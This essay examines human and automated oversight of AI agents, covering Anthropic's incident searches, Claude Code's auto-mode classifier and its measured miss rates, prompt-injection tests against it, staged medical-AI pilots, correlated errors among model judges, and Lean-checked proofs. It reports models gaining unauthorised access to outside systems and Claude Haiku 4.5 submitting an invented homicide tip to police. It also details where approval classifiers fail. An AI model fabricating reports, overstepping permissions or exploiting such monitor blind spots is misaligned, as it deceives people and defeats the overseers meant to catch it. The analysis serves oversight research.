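Anthropic's searches show how rare the worst cases can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did) and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed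 those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

If each incident had filled a single transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the four. Filtering by risk made the search feasible. But the first scan missed the January incident because it didn't include the relevant transcripts, and a larger sample from the same set would not have helped.

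### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Many users of coding agents have moved from approving each step to stepping in when they choose. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use tracked this shift in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops) among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

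Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which seems right. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to change course. If experienced users had stopped caring, they would probably interrupt less often.

The study doesn't show whether the new strategy is safe, because it counts interruptions but not the errors that users missed. Experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interrupting, and nobody knows in how many of those they should have stepped in. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help. The Decoder,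 an AI news site, summarized the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The comparison between new and experienced users has weaknesses too. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have been more skilled from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

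Among users of Anthropic's models outside Claude Code, some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, but users also have the most trouble following what the agent is doing on complex tasks.

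The agent can pause for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it makes errors confidently. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

The most encouraging figures cover Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the drop in interventions may be a result of the better performance rather than a cause of it.

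Anthropic concludes that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the test should be whether people can monitor and intervene. The company sells the agent and benefits when it is interrupted less, though the evidence on tired reviewers supports the same conclusion. To show that supervision is as safe as approval, researchers would have to give comparable tasks to users who approve each action and users who supervise, then count the defects each group missed. The result might not apply to benefits letters or medicine, since software is unusually easy to test before release. Automatic approval is now the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so future users can end up supervising this way without choosing to.

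### Loosening supervision in stages

An organisation can start by approving every decision and relax this as evidence builds. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

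By the rule of three, if physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. These estimates assume one decision per patient and physicians who spot every error, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Utah's older pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, is more cautious. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. They then check 5 to 10 percent of cases each month, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

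| | New acne prescriptions | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves first | Patients 1 to 100 | Patients 1 to 250 |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Patients 101 to 500 | The next 1,000 patients |
| From then on | A weekly sample | 5–10% of cases a month |
| Error rate still possible after a clean first stage | 3% | 1.2% |
| Error rate still possible after a clean second stage | 0.6% | 0.24% |

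Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second stage with lighter review of renewals, in which the company samples 10 percent of cases. Even if no errors were found, the true error rate could still be almost 0.9 percent.

It is odd that the acne pilot needs fewer patients than the renewal pilot to move to the next stage, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis, while a renewal continues a doctor's earlier decision. The better argument for the smaller numbers is that acne creams can do only limited damage and patients can stop using them. But if the AI mistakes another condition for acne, the patient may wait weeks for a cream to work before anyone suspects the diagnosis is wrong.

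From the 101st patient on, the prescription takes effect before a physician has looked at it, so safety depends on how soon a physician reviews it and whether somebody can reach the patient. In the last stage, safety depends on the size of the sample. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 percent of prescriptions contained an error, they would need about 15 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Early results also go out of date if the company changes the model or a different kind of patient starts to use it.

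The renewals pilot met resistance before it had relaxed any oversight. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and urged immediate suspension. The state replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that unclear cases go to a physician automatically and that patients can ask for human review. In June the pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Relaxing oversight in stages at least allows a programme to remain at its current stage.

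### An AI interview and a physician's decision

Google researchers have tried to save physicians' time while still having a physician approve every diagnosis before the patient receives it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE), a system that interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if necessary. The system then writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

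The physician supervises the interview from a distance but is still in the loop for the decision. Unlike in Utah's later stages, no advice is supposed to reach the patient before the physician decides, so a wrong diagnosis does no harm in the meantime. Because patients have to wait for that decision, the design is unsuitable for emergencies.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restriction. Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Experienced physicians oversaw the work without knowing who had conducted each interview, and other physicians rated the results. The top diagnosis was right in 81.7 percent of cases for g-AMIE, 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 53.3 percent for the early-career physicians.

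Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study, though the exact saving is uncertain because the figures come from different studies. g-AMIE kept to the restriction on advice in 90 percent of the 60 interviews. In the other six, the patient got some advice before any physician had reviewed the case.

The physicians accepted g-AMIE's draft message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of cases. Their edits improved the diagnosis in four cases (6.7 percent) and made it worse in 13 (21.7 percent). They made other useful changes, such as adding advice to seek more urgent care, but here again people had trouble improving on a system that was better at the task than they were.

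Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates clinicians because they don't normally work this way. The patients were also actors following a script, while real patients may forget or hide symptoms. The time savings seem more likely than the ranking to carry over to other settings, because they come from physicians no longer having to do the interview. In the benefits office, the model could similarly collect missing facts from claimants, and an official could decide each difficult claim afterwards.

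### A false tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One page described the murder and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

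Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police knew nothing until the company told them nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The company had kept a record, so review afterwards was possible, but for ten weeks it led to nothing. The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out filling in forms. An alert built from the same list would have missed the tip. So would a classifier for unexpected internet access, because the test gave the model access on purpose.

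The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If it had reached a detective, it could have quickly caused harm that was hard to repair. Investigators might have spent days on a witness who didn't exist, and a family might have heard that there was news. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is accurate, but the company's supervision was not the reason.

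Defenders of on-the-loop designs can fairly argue that this test was poorly monitored, and that an official with a proper alert and a daily sample might have done better. An alert for any form sent to a public authority would have been easy to build, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it. A daily sample could easily have missed the tip, which was a single form in a single run. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

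## Can an automated check replace the person who approves?

An automated approver is a program, usually another AI model, that allows or blocks each action in place of a reviewer. It can keep pace with an agent, and it doesn't get tired. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as an option in March 2026. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and announced on 22 October that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions started by a script or set up for US health-privacy law still began in manual mode, where the user approves most actions.

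The check that auto mode replaces was often weak. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But the same users were able to say no, since they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude showed them.

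### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March design, in which an action can pass at any of three tiers.

The first tier covers actions that auto mode always allows. These include actions that can't change the system, such as reading files and searching, and actions the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends advance approvals that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the later checks.

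The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of these files, so the user can review a bad edit later and undo it.

The third tier handles all other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, and changes to files outside the project. It is a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. Its first stage gives only a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If this stage allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

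Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removed what the agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker can plant instructions there for an AI system to read, which is called prompt injection. A separate program scans the tool output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

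The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tools' results, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic also tested the classifier with that material included, and it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When the classifier received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

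The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as permanently deleting data, sending it outside, or skipping a safety check. Whether an action is blocked depends largely on what the user authorised. According to Anthropic's current documentation, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. The classifier is supposed to block some actions even when the user directly requests them, including any attempt to send secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

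At the benefits office, an agent with this kind of approver could read a claimant's file and edit a draft letter freely. The classifier would check any attempt to change a payment or post the letter. If the official had written "update this claimant's address" and the agent tried to change the bank account, the classifier should block it. But if the letter left out the hardship payment, the classifier would probably still let the agent post it, because the official asked for the letter to be posted. Auto mode checks whether the agent is allowed to take an action, so the office would still need another way to check whether the letter is right.

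### What happens after a block

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In one example from Anthropic, a staff member asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

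After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user. This handoff from an automatic check to a person is called escalation. If the agent is running unattended, the program shuts down instead.

The user therefore learns when the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent, but not when it lets a dangerous action through. Users can add rules that require their approval every time for certain actions, and these rules apply before the classifier runs. A few requests reach the user whatever the settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists deleting critical folders among the actions that no mode approves automatically.

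### How often it was wrong in March 2026

An automated approver's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured the false-negative rate on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

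| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions let through (52 real) | Data leaks let through (1,000 invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier lets through about 3 of the dangerous actions (17 percent of 20) and blocks about 40 harmless ones (0.4 percent of 9,980). The first stage alone would let through only one dangerous action but would block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 800 needless blocks but lets through about two more dangerous actions.

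In this example the check blocks about 57 actions, and only 17 of those blocks are justified. A user who keeps finding that blocked actions were harmless may start approving them without review, so approval fatigue could return when blocked actions are escalated.

The 17 percent is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases (nine of 52). The true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 percent, which would mean between two and six of the 20 dangerous actions. The cases also came only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may well be harder for a classifier to detect too.

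In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push. Users know what they meant, so they have an advantage over the classifier if they are paying attention. Anthropic acknowledged this at the time, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts but arguably a step back for anyone who checked each action carefully.

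### The test against 1,053 people

To find out how people compare, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured.

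The human testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since the testers let most dangerous commands through even when they were fresh.

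Supporters of human review might reply that a person and a classifier together should do better than either alone. The published counts make it possible to work out by how much:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. If either could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If each session had 50 requests, the testers would have answered more than 52,000 requests to stop those six commands, or about 8,800 requests for each one.

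People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16, or 13.6 percent. They stopped nearly 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

A better reviewer would add more. In Biro and colleagues' experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients, at most 35 percent of the doctors caught any given error. A reviewer who stopped 35 percent of what the classifier missed would bring the total stopped to about 93 percent. That gain would matter where one mistake could do serious damage, but the reviewer would have to stay that attentive through thousands of harmless requests.

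The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and many may have wanted to finish and get paid, while a developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the command. The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, and the result means little without the false-positive rate. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default. Still, these problems seem unlikely to reverse a gap as large as 14 to 89 percent for routine requests.

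### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

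This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised people to keep manual review for high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual sessions. Serious harm would then be more common in those sessions even if both modes were equally safe. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. The grading model may have made mistakes, but these would explain the gap only if they affected one mode more than the other.

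The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Looking closely at two important changes a day is a different job from clicking through 50 requests in an afternoon, so this advice is consistent with the experiment in which people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Some users already divide their work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer named Kai who uses auto mode for all of his own coding but reviews each action when Claude comments on other people's code on his behalf.

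### What outside testers found

Anthropic commissioned two of the outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across these attacks and a second set that it never had access to. The attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so the 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

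The other test, by Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The ten repeats of each attack are not independent, so the result is better treated as 72 failed attacks. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4 percent for new attacks. The test also can't show much about how well the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 percent of the attacks without it. The effect of automatic approval is easier to see in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a similar reviewer cut the success rate of attacks from 19 percent to just under 6 percent.

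Independent researchers have reported less encouraging results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks in which the aim was clear but the limits were not, such as a clean-up that didn't specify what to delete. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the dangerous actions. Part of the reason was that the second tier lets edits inside the project skip the classifier, and these edits made up 37 percent of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones.

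Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks on purpose, so they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent. Their test also predates the changes Anthropic made before August, which gave the classifier more information about the project. But unclear instructions are common in ordinary work, and Anthropic itself had found the classifier weakest on them.

A more recent test suggests that the classifier's main problem is missing information. In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the instructions in a project file. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two apart. The researchers ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, and 14.8 percent ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent with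 no approval. In a second set of 102 tasks, where the harm was hidden in a tool that the command started, auto mode reduced the share that ended in harm only from 71.6 to 62.7 percent.

The agent in these runs came from another developer, and a model from OpenAI replaced Anthropic's own classifier, so the figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product customers use. The runs without approval also used different surrounding software. Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by keeping the agent, the approving model and Claude Code the same and changing only the method of approval. Their method, Caper, runs a command in a sealed copy of the project without internet access, records what changed and gives the approving model a short report. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. With Caper in Claude Code, the share of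 harmed tasks fell from 14.8 to 10 percent in the first set and from 62.7 to 6.9 percent in the second.

Showing the approving model what a command had actually done also reduced false alarms. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In the full version of Caper, the model blocked 1 percent of the twins. Without the report of effects, it blocked 61.8 percent, and it did no better when it had to predict the effects from the files.

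The benefits office could use this idea by trying a payment change on a copy of its accounts and showing the approver which balances moved. This wouldn't work for everything, because some actions, such as posting a letter, can't be undone. Caper also can't undo effects that leave its sealed copy.

In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with Rehberger that only a sandbox makes unattended agents safe against a determined attacker. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Earlier that month, Willison had accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval,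 but pointed to the 11 percent that it missed and asked for more independent confirmation.

Anthropic largely agrees about isolation. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published at the launch in March, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. The company's objection to relying on a sandbox alone is practical, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new ability and many tasks need network access. Where that access is unavoidable, a classifier is useful as a second barrier, but it doesn't justify giving an agent passwords it doesn't need.

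### Do models share blind spots?

The more general objection is that one AI model may fail to notice another's mistakes because it would make the same ones. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model marked other models' answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

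*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. This is a concern because people will trust AI checkers more as the remaining mistakes get harder to see.

Using a whole panel of models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The value of *n* judges depends on the average correlation *r* between their errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always fail together. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

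*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

Nine AI judges whose errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges can't raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Human annotators' errors also overlap, but less, and the corresponding figure for them was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula and put a panel of 21 AI judges at 2.6 votes.

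A common suggestion is to take the checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether simple claims were true. If two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose a second checker joins a classifier that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, and either can block. With the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured by reading the models' internal states, 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, the formula gives:

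| Second checker | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 17%, errors unrelated | 0 | 2.9% |
| Misses 17%, different family | 0.26 | 6.6% |
| Misses 17%, same family | 0.36 | 8.0% |
| Misses 8%, same family | 0.36 | 5.0% |

A second checker is worth having even if it misses some of the same problems as the first, as long as its extra false alarms are tolerable. But finding a more accurate checker helps more here than switching to another model family. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, switching families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Correlations for true-or-false claims may not apply to dangerous commands, so the table shows only the general pattern.

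An automated check may miss the same errors as the AI it checks, even if it uses a different kind of AI. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specially for making decisions and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong in the same places.

Defenders of auto mode can reply that its classifier has a different job from the agent's. It only has to compare an action with what the user asked for, not solve the task, and it never receives the reasoning that led the agent astray. This is a good argument, but nobody seems to have measured how much these differences reduce the correlation between the agent's errors and the classifier's. People have shared blind spots too, as the six commands in Anthropic's experiment showed. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent and the classifier came from different companies, but harmful actions still got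 through because the classifier couldn't see what the commands did. Giving it that information would have helped more than adding another model.

### Who checks the checker?

If one AI system approves another's actions, someone still has to check whether the approver works. Critics compare this to police overseeing themselves. Emre Kazim argues in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) that the comparison holds only if the oversight is circular and opaque. He wants one AI system to watch another under rules that people set, with records people can inspect and actions they can reverse. Kazim's company, Holistic AI, sells AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

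Auto mode meets these conditions only in part. People wrote its rules, and users can look up what it blocked. But Anthropic supplies both the agent and the classifier, and in March both could run on the same model, Sonnet 4.6. Users can print the default rules, though Anthropic warns in its documentation that the rules on its servers can differ. Many of the most important actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

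Reading a random sample of the actions the approver allowed is a slow way to test it. In the earlier example, the approver allows about 9,940 actions, of which about 3 are dangerous. A reviewer would have to read about 6,300 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous action.

It is much quicker to plant dangerous actions and count how many get through, as Anthropic did with its testers. The benefits office could give its approver 300 forbidden payment changes in a test copy of its system. If the approver missed 33, the office could estimate the miss rate at 11 percent, to within about four percentage points. It would also need to include harmless changes to check that the approver wasn't simply blocking everything, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

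This takes a few hours of staff time, but it measures only the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant. Before July 2026, for example, few people would have thought to plant a made-up tip to a murder investigation.

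## Can machines help people judge work they cannot check alone?

Scalable oversight uses machines to make errors easier to see but leaves the decision to a person, whereas an automated approver decides in the reviewer's place. The aim of scalable oversight is to let people keep judging AI systems that produce more work, and harder work, than anyone could check unaided.

Suppose a claimant's file at the benefits office runs to 60 pages, and a note on page 41 shows that the claimant is behind with the rent. Without help, an official must read most of the file to find that note. If a machine supplies the page number and flags that the letter doesn't mention the hardship payment, the official can check this in about a minute and then decide what goes in the letter. But if the official accepts such remarks without opening page 41, the machine is in effect making that decision.

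Human judgement also matters before a system goes into use, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is good or merely convincing will reward answers for being convincing. Much of the research on scalable oversight aims to improve these ratings.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a mathematical proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A small core program, the kernel, does the final check. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it independently. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive the accompanying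 text is.

A mathematician who relies on such a proof therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the model that wrote the proof. The kernel can have bugs, and in August 2026 its developers published an account of one of the kind that can let a false proof through. Still, a few people can check one small program far more thoroughly than they could check hundreds of papers.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, notes that the three withdrawn papers, which had a sign error, did not. This is what one would expect if formal checking works, but it is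 weak evidence, because three papers picked at random would all have lacked code about one time in six.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives an example of a formal version that uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a statement. Someone would soon notice this mistake, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

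The formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. Anyone who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the conjecture itself.

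Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and a person would need to read the roughly 5,600 lines that contain the definitions. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions. Running the check can be difficult too. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check a Lean proof by machine, but the Xena author's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

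People have also used formal tools outside mathematics to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. The same limit applies there. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that verification can't settle the question "did I write down the right thing?" For most of what generative AI produces, such as a summary of a case file, nobody can define a correct or fair output in a formal language like Lean.

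### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads another system's output and lists possible faults for a person to judge. The hope is that finding faults is easier than doing the work, and *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports some support for this. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, answered only 15.7 percent of the test questions correctly, but when it criticised answers, a much stronger model agreed with 95.3 percent of its verdicts. The study used the stronger model in place of an answer key, so any mistakes the two models share would count as agreement.

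In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained language models to critique computer code. Their critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on every proposed change to its internal code, and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer did much better when it could read the whole code base and not just the change. Positive reactions don't measure how many bugs it missed, though, and Trębacz warns that developers may come to rely on it too much.

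Scientific papers are a harder test, because experts disagree about them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, and the top-rated human review 48.2 percent, on a measure that counted criticisms as good if they were correct, important and well supported. But the AI's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews repeated one another much more than human reviews did. One of the scientists found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought human reviews made points "that can only come from years of experience".

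When a critic finds more real faults but also raises more false ones, a person has to tell them apart. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts do this with an AI panel that rated teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the panel's ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Even when they spotted an error, they often did not change their own rating.

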